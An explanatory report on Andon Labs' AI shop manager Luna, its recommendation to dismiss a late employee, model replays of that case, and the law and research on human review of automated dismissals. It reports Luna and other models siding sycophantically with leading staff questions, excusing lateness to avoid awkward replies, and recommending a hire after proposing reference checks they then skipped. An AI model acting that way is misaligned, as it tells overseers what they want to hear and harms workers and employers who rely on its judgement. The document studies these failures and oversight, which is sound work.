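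Luna also gave employees little authority to act when it was unavailable. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, visited the shop and tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. An experienced shop assistant would normally have been allowed to make the sale. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna. Its payment links failed, its instructions contradicted one another, and the mugs arrived broken.

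### How the dismissal came about

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the handbook rule and Andon Labs' instructions to Luna, and TechFeed gives the fullest account of the steps. The sequence below combines the two accounts.

| What happened | Who took the initiative |
|---|---|
| Luna wrote a handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. | Luna |
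| An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded six of these and let the other 11 pass. | Nobody |
| Staff told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was the right fit. | Andon Labs |
| Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. | Luna, in reply |
| Staff pointed out that formal talks and a written warning had already taken place. | Andon Labs |
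| Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. | Luna, in reply |
| Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. | Andon Labs |

On one shift when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Luna listed several of these problems in its recommendation and offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative to dismissal. It also suggested dismissing the employee in a conversation, which meant that a person had to do it.

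Press accounts differ on which model Luna was using at the time of the dismissal. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model SFist had named in April. But according to Andon Labs' own announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8, and the reason for the dismissal was repeated lateness. The company presumably changed the model after the shop opened. The date of the dismissal is less certain than that of the announcement, because News Anyway describes a July incident as happening after the dismissal.

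The earlier warnings matter more than the model because the handbook made a written warning the first step. If nobody had yet given one, Luna's first proposal roughly followed its own policy. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe this proposal as a formal warning, while TechFeed describes it as a spoken one. Dismissal became the natural next step only when staff told Luna that the warnings were already on record.

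The accounts of where those warnings came from are hard to reconcile. Ynetnews and The Next Web report that Luna issued escalating warnings for months and arranged extra training, but Andon Labs counted 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings. Both could be true if the earlier warnings concerned the company card or other conduct, or if the count covers a different period. If Luna did issue the warnings, it later forgot them, as it did its handbook.

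### Judgement or a leading question

Staff asked Luna to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", a question people tend to ask when they already suspect the answer is no. According to TechFeed, they also told it to look for grounds for dismissal. Luna had not been considering dismissing anyone, and each time it moved closer to doing so, a person had just given it a reason. Language models often side with whoever is talking to them, so Luna may simply have inferred what the staff wanted to hear.

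Some evidence suggests that Luna did more than that. It did not recommend dismissal straight away, and it changed its recommendation after receiving a fact that mattered under its own rules. It also looked beyond lateness and proposed a milder alternative. A human manager reading the file for the first time might have answered similarly. The published sequence is consistent with either explanation.

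Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs did not explain why, but it concluded that the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. Someone on the social network X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not have dismissed the employee. Andon Labs then tested that model, and it recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

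The replays show that Luna's recommendation recurs across models and runs. But each model was run only three times, and a model that recommends dismissal 70 per cent of the time would do so in all three runs about a third of the time. The four consistent models may therefore be less consistent than they look. If the replays included the staff's prompts along with the employee's record, they also repeated the leading question. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals suggest that the question did not force the answer, but they don't show how much it influenced the other models.

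GPT-4o's result doesn't settle this either. TechFeed links the model's reluctance to its reputation for sycophancy, but acknowledges that the test can't prove the connection. Sycophancy could explain either result, because a sycophantic model might spare the employee or might just as easily please the staff member asking about dismissal.

In a better test, Andon Labs would ask the models the same question about an employee who was nearly always on time. If a model then argued for dismissal because of two late buses and a forgotten email, its answer would mostly be a result of the question, not the employee's record. Andon Labs could also give the models the full record and ask only for a routine monthly review, to see whether they raised the problem themselves.

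In the case of the missed deadline, suppose the manager asks an agent whether the engineering lead is really the right person for the job. The agent could search a year of messages and list his late replies and broken promises. She might take this as independent confirmation of her doubts, even though her question determined what the agent looked for.

The final human review has a similar weakness, because the company that approved the dismissal had also told Luna to consider it. The reviewers could still have caught a false claim about the employee's record, but they were unlikely to ask whether anyone should have raised dismissal at all.

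### Forgetting the rule and failing to use it

Andon Labs told The Star that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Like Claudius, Luna relies on stored notes, and a note helps only if the agent looks it up at the right moment. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs thinks current agents follow direct instructions well but struggle to retain knowledge over long periods and to act without being asked.

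These two failures need different fixes. An ordinary time-clock program could count late arrivals and send Luna the handbook rule after the third. That would probably work better than relying on a language model to remember the rule. It would help less if Luna read the rule and excused the employee anyway.

The incident in July suggests that this can happen. An employee told Luna to expect them half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, wrote "no stress, get here safe" and recorded the matter as "no issue". If News Anyway has the order of events right, the dismissal had already brought the attendance policy to Luna's attention. Luna may have lost the handbook again, but it may also have chosen a friendly reply over an awkward one.

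Lenience can be sensible, as when a manager moves a shift for an employee who is caring for a sick parent. Luna, however, seems to have excused people without finding out whether they had a good reason, so it could not tell a temporary difficulty from a habit. It also was not there in person to see customers waiting at the door. A late opening hurt customers and the company, neither of whom took part in the conversation.

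### Hiring the replacement

After the dismissal, Luna looked for a replacement, and Andon Labs used one of the applications for a second set of replays. The application gave several reasons for caution, including frequent job changes. In all 21 runs, three for each of seven models, the model recommended hiring the applicant and treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience.

When Andon Labs then reminded the models of what the dismissed employee had done, they now proposed checking the applicant's references first in 18 of the 21 runs. In the real case, Luna could not reach any of the applicant's listed references. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, and the models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant did not get the job because Andon Labs eventually required at least one confirmed reference before any hire.

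The same thing had happened with the forged board minutes in the newsroom shop, where an agent proposed a sensible check and then went ahead without it. In the San Francisco shop, a rule that people had made binding worked better than the caution the models had expressed a few steps earlier. Such a rule shuts out good applicants whose former bosses don't answer the phone, but the company can see that drawback and decide whether to accept it.

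Andon Labs summed up these results in the title of its August post, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*. A habit of agreeing with whoever is addressing it could explain why an agent does both, since an employee who is late wants to hear that it doesn't matter and an applicant wants the job. An agent with this habit would also go along with a staff member who hinted at dismissal. But the habit doesn't explain why Luna rejected the computer science students or why it first proposed a warning, so it is at most a strong tendency.

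### What the workers and the founder think

A few days after the announcement, a part-time employee who had worked at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires (2026), "It's the easiest job I've ever had." He described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him. He said his former colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna was not running the shop profitably.

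His calm is understandable, because he had kept his job and Andon Labs guaranteed his pay. Under a lenient and distant manager, employees who dislike conflict may enjoy the freedom, while those who arrive on time see that a colleague can come in late for months without consequences. In a larger team, they might begin to resent each other or start coming in late themselves. Andon Market, with about three employees, is too small to show how far this would go.

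Lukas Petersson, the co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, and that the experiment had not shown an AI to be more ruthless. His company would have intervened if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision, but in his view Luna had not. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so he is probably right about the timing. But Andon Market had no human manager for comparison. A human might also have spoken to the employee after the third late arrival and prevented the next 14, in which case the slower dismissal was not kinder.

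Petersson is less reassuring about later models, saying that "the models are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals" and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. According to etailment, he has also referred to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. A company that chose its AI manager by profit would then tend to get one with less of the patience that Luna's employees liked. The evidence of Luna's kindness applies only to the Claude models that Andon Labs used in 2026, and an owner can switch to a different model within an afternoon.

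He nevertheless expects AI to run whole companies and employ people, because it will be able to do much valuable work but will need people for physical tasks. His business depends on that forecast. In its entry on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Andon Labs promises organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". Yet people at Andon Labs noticed the lateness, found out that Luna had forgotten the handbook, and stopped it from hiring someone whose references it could not reach. They may have intervened late, but without them the shop would have kept one unreliable employee and perhaps hired another.

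### The café in Stockholm

According to Fortune (2026), Mona, the lead agent at the Stockholm café, advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made offers by itself. It had more trouble with the kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes examples from Andon Labs' own report. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes went off too quickly, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

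The baristas put the strangest items the AI had ordered on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". Employees usually have to be careful about mocking a boss in public, so the joke suggests that the baristas were not much afraid of the AI. They were able to correct it and joke about its mistakes partly because those mistakes were obvious to anyone in the kitchen. An unfair shift plan or a wrongly rejected applicant would have been harder to notice.

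The café has also had a labour inspection, according to Fortune. Unlike a reviewer at Andon Labs, an inspector works for neither the company nor the agent. An inspection could catch errors like Luna's approval of shifts on all seven days, even when the employee had asked for the hours and the company had not noticed.

### One small shop with a great deal of publicity

Andon Market is a single shop with a handful of employees, and only one has lost a job on Luna's recommendation. Andon Labs called the dismissal "a single event" and admitted that it had to remind Luna to act. The model behind Luna changed at least twice in five months, so the shop's results come from more than one model. The employees knew they were part of an experiment that reporters kept visiting, which may have affected how they treated Luna and how openly they talked about it.

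Profit is a poor measure of how well Luna manages the staff. NDTV, citing TIME, reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. The Hustle reported a loss of $62,000 after four months, probably confusing the money left with the money spent. By mid-September the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic roughly the same amount for the AI. The fall in the balance plus the takings would cover about $59,000 of spending. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and Luna had already spent about $15,000 on stock in the early weeks, leaving very little for wages. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying some of the costs separately, so a late opening or a generous day off may barely affect the balance Luna is supposed to increase.

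The operator also gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it, and conceded that his own article was helping. Petersson told Good Morning America that the company wants to find out where current models fail, not to show that AI should run every shop. The published failures partly support him, since a company that wanted only praise would probably not have reported the forgotten handbook. But an AI boss's failures also attract attention, and Andon Labs chose which incidents to publish and which models to replay.

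In mid-September a reporter from the news site SFGate found no customers in the shop and nothing useful to buy, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Around the same time, Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its platform. Other owners who use it may not guarantee their employees' pay or read the agent's conversations. An employee who is late 17 times might then keep the job indefinitely, or lose it after the agent misreads the rota.

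## Human review of automated dismissals: the Uber rulings and the laws on oversight

Before Andon Labs dismissed the employee who had been late in San Francisco, its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation. An employer can cite such a review as evidence that a person made the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human review at the ride-hailing company Uber and found that it had been little more than symbolic for three of the four drivers in the case.

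### How Uber closed the drivers' accounts

Uber told each of the four drivers that it had closed their account because of fraud. The decision was final, and they could no longer find work through the app. Uber regards its drivers as self-employed, so closing an account is not strictly a dismissal. In January 2026 the same court refused to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU agency that studies working conditions. But closing an account cuts off a driver's income as suddenly as losing a job would.

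The process began with a program called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) takes an example from the judgment in which a driver repeatedly cancels rides within a short time. The driver may be cheating, or may have a faulty car or a run of threatening passengers, and these explanations cannot be told apart by counting cancellations.

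Uber said that its risk team then investigated. Under internal protocols, the staff had to look at facts besides the software's signal, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. On paper, this was close supervision. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and ruled that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

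### Why the appeal court disagreed

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even then, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

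Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough, a company could escape the article by having someone click a button. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities therefore require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings.

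Uber's own privacy statement described closing accounts for fraud as automated decision-making, which counted against the company. The messages to the three successful drivers did not mention anything specific they had done, and nobody at Uber had contacted them for their side of the story. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had called after a temporary block and whose outcome depended on that call. The court also noted that the team worked in Kraków, Poland, though staff there could still phone drivers in London.

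The appeal court concluded that Uber had not shown its staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber lost because it could not show what their review had changed; the court did not find that the staff had never opened the files. The ruling overturned the earlier finding, as a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer explains in a note (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and its message to the driver described the conduct in question. The court found it plausible that a person had really been involved in the decision. An interview gives a driver the chance to explain circumstances such as a faulty car, although it does not prove that the interviewer listened.

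### A right to reasons, with a gap in it

The drivers had also asked how the system worked. Uber refused to explain, arguing that the answer would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court held that these concerns could not justify withholding everything. According to Metikoš, a company has to disclose which factors it considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons for the decision.

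The drivers did not get this information immediately after winning. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to decisions that are solely automated. A worker has just as much reason to want an explanation when a person makes the final decision but depends heavily on an algorithm. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Article 86 of the final version of the EU's AI Act partly fills the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a person makes them.

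A case about the German credit agency Schufa also made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to another company. Schufa produced credit scores, and banks decided on the loans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice agreed with its adviser, the Advocate General, that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An employer who nearly always dismisses whoever a vendor's software ranks last could face the same argument.

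### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Main test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" | Duties for employment systems start in December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | A decision to end a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being" | Member states have until 2 December 2026 to adopt it |
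| California, SB 947 | An employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss | Starts on 1 July 2027 |

The AI Act classifies systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal, assigning tasks and monitoring staff as high-risk. Their developers must design them so that an overseer can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The overseer must remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on such systems. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but postponed them.

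A company could satisfy Article 14 with loose supervision, in which staff watch the system and can intervene but don't have to approve each decision. Biber, writing about the 2021 draft, argues that oversight rules alone cannot make a system or its decisions legitimate, and that the system's use must also be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

The Platform Work Directive is stricter about the most serious decisions. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons and, if the worker asks, review the decision. Self-employed drivers have these protections too, so the January 2026 ruling does not remove them. But the directive covers only work through digital platforms, not work in a shop or an ordinary office. Its wording also leaves unclear how carefully the person must consider each decision, so a company could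 still try to comply with the kind of review the Amsterdam court called symbolic.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work as well as dismissal. Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025) reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower law, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that the vetoed bill also protected independent contractors. The new law protects only employees, so a driver in the position of the four in Amsterdam could fall outside it.

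Under the enacted text of the California law, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may rely primarily on an automated system to decide to fire someone if a person corroborates the decision. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more strictly, as banning employers from relying on AI for that decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system and that a person reviewed the decision, and must give the name or number of someone to contact. On request, the employer must also describe the employee's own data that the system used.

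National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which software reads time cards and flags an employee as frequently absent. The reviewer opens the personnel file, sees that the employee is on legally protected leave, and stops the dismissal. The reviewer catches the mistake because the file contains information the software did not use. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. A reviewer who only checked the time cards would see the same absences and confirm the mistake.

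An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. The final text lists witness interviews among the sources a reviewer may use, but it doesn't require anyone to speak to the employee. A Californian employer could therefore comply without taking the step that persuaded the Amsterdam court in the fourth driver's case.

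The law is stronger on proof, because once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it lacked that kind of evidence. But an employee can't sue under the law. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, the labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

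All these rules focus on large decisions, of which dismissal is the clearest example, but workers can also lose income through many small ones. In a collective action against Uber, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* claims that software sets drivers' pay and assigns their rides with no human involvement. Economists working for the claimant estimate that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. These are one side's preliminary figures, and no court has tested them. If the claim is right, reviewing account closures would not address this loss, and nobody could approve every ride in advance.

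### Who answers for the decision

The simplest argument for human review is that someone has to answer for the decision. A dismissed worker can ask a manager for reasons, and a judge can question that manager. A language model will also produce reasons if asked, but they may not be what led to its recommendation, and it has no job or reputation to lose. The argument assumes that the manager had a real choice, but a junior reviewer with three minutes for each file has little, and may end up taking the blame for a system that someone else bought.

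A hearing can also make the decision more accurate, because the people involved know things that aren't in the data. The driver knows why the rides fell through, just as the engineering lead in the missed-deadline dispute knows that his programmer is leaving. An appeal gives the worker a second chance to supply such facts, but only if the worker knows what the accusation is. Three of the four drivers had been told only that they had committed fraud.

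The employer's interests may also differ from the worker's. Uber loses money when it misses a fraudster, but when it dismisses an innocent driver, the driver bears most of the loss. A company will therefore tend to set its software to risk wrongful dismissals rather than miss fraud. Uber's risk team worked for Uber too, and a reviewer inside the company can correct a factual error more easily than a policy of accepting that risk, so workers also need courts, inspectors or unions.

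An Italian court went further and held that a person must make the decision even if the software is perfect. In 2016 a program for assigning teachers to schools sent thousands of them to the wrong places. Biber describes how the Administrative Court of Lazio ruled in 2019 that software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in such decisions. The ruling concerned a public authority, however, and private employers usually have more freedom in how they decide.

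Human judgement is also flawed, because managers have favourites and get tired. Waiting for a person to decide also takes time, as it did in the Philippine hiring experiment. If Uber blocks a driver's account while a fraud case awaits review, an innocent driver loses income every day. If it leaves the account open, passengers or the company may lose money to a guilty driver.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

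Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known case against relying on human review. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because it reassures the public without fixing the software. He proposed that before an algorithm is used for any decisions, the agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it.

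More recent evidence comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates from résumés of comparable quality, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with ones that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Even participants who had a low opinion of the recommendations were sometimes influenced by them.

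The participants were not deciding about real jobs, and a choice between similar résumés is easier to influence than a decision to dismiss someone whose file contains clear evidence. But the experiment shows a weakness in reviewing cases one at a time. Each choice was defensible by itself because the candidate was qualified, so the bias appeared only when the researchers counted the choices together.

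Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that Meta employees complained that AI tools had disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave as candidates for redundancy. If that is true, a manager who checked one name at a time might have found a plausible reason for each. To detect the pattern, someone would have had to compare the people who were selected with those who were not.

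Experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) had less discouraging results. They asked people in the Netherlands which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's, and the same was true of 1,345 civil servants in a later experiment. In one of the three experiments, however, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. A reviewer with this bias might miss errors about some workers that they would catch about others.

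The participants in these studies were not judging whether a real person should lose a job, so the studies don't provide a reliable estimate of how many wrongful dismissals a reviewer would catch. They do suggest that the result of a review depends on what the reviewer sees and when.

### Fifty wrong dismissals in a thousand

The following example uses invented numbers. An AI recommends 1,000 dismissals, and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers see each recommendation before reading the file, spend three minutes on the file, and catch 40 per cent of the errors. In 50 hours, they prevent 20 wrongful dismissals and miss 30.

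At this rate a reviewer sees one wrong recommendation in every 20, or about one an hour. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 95 per cent of the time. The employer would have trouble noticing missed mistakes, because it sees only that reviewers reversed 20 recommendations out of 1,000. The reversal rate would be the same 2 per cent if the AI had made only 20 mistakes and the reviewers had caught them all.

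Suppose reviewers read the evidence and record their own decision before they see the recommendation. They then can't just look for reasons to agree with it, and any disagreement prompts a second look. Suppose also that this takes six minutes and raises the share they catch to 60 per cent. The last row of the table covers the case where reviewers also make a 15-minute call to each worker and catch 80 per cent.

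| Method of review | Errors caught | Errors left | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Two reviewers, recommendation first, judging separately | 32 | 18 | 100 |
| Evidence first | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Evidence first, plus a call to the worker | 40 | 10 | 350 |

The second row resembles the process Uber described, in which two employees both had to agree. If each misses 60 per cent of the errors independently, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, or 18 of the 50. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, 30 errors remain and the employer has paid for 100 hours. Requiring two approvals is therefore a much better check when the reviewers can't see each other's answers.

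Reading the evidence first has limits too. Reviewers who know that the software flagged every file they receive already know what it recommends, so the employer would have to mix in files of workers the software had not flagged. The employer could also include some cases it knows were wrongly flagged, to measure how many errors the reviewers catch. Neither step helps when the decisive fact is missing from the file, so the calls are worth making even though they take most of the time.

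More careful reviewers may also reverse sound recommendations. If they wrongly spare 4 per cent of the other 950 people, 38 people keep their jobs even though the employer had good grounds to dismiss them, which is more than the 30 wrongful dismissals the evidence-first method prevents. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what those people did, because keeping employees who are sometimes late does far less harm than keeping drivers who cheat passengers.

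The cost looks modest next to what is at stake for the workers. At a hypothetical wage of $40 an hour, the quick review costs $2,000 and the most thorough one $14,000, or $14 a case. An employer would owe the same $14,000 in penalties for 28 violations of the Californian law. But a company that expects the labour commissioner to find only a handful of violations could save money by skipping the review.

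### The limits that Wikipedia's editors negotiated

In all these schemes, the employer or the state decides how review will work, but Wikipedia's volunteers had a say in how it worked there. In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that automatically removed vandalism such as spam, profanity and deliberately false information. It caught about 70 per cent of the edits identified as vandalism. It also removed edits without human approval, so it could delete an editor's honest contribution.

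University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study of this period by Jason Thatcher and colleagues, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. They analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the bot was going through approval. Contributors objected to a program judging their work, so the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions.

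The contributors could not change the bot themselves, so they complained to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, and the committee went back to the developers. Thatcher calls this a negotiation and says it showed that people need to stay involved. But the bot kept working under loose supervision. People controlled its rules and dealt with complaints, without approving each deletion in advance. The university reports that error rates fell over time but gives no figures.

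This arrangement suited Wikipedia because of conditions that many workplaces lack. Anyone can restore a deleted edit in seconds, whereas a driver can't get back a month's lost income by winning an appeal. The debate was public, and the committee did not profit from the bot. The editors were also volunteers who could leave without losing income, which made it easier to complain. An Uber driver who objects to the fraud rules may reasonably worry about drawing the risk team's attention.

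Parts of it could still work in a company. Staff could negotiate what an agent may do before it starts, and someone outside the management line could hear appeals. The two team leads might agree that the agent can move a handover date by up to three days, and that either of them can reverse the change within a day. They might also insist that a person hear a colleague's side before the agent recommends moving that colleague to another team. Because they would set these limits before knowing whom the agent would find at fault next, each would have a reason to make them fair.
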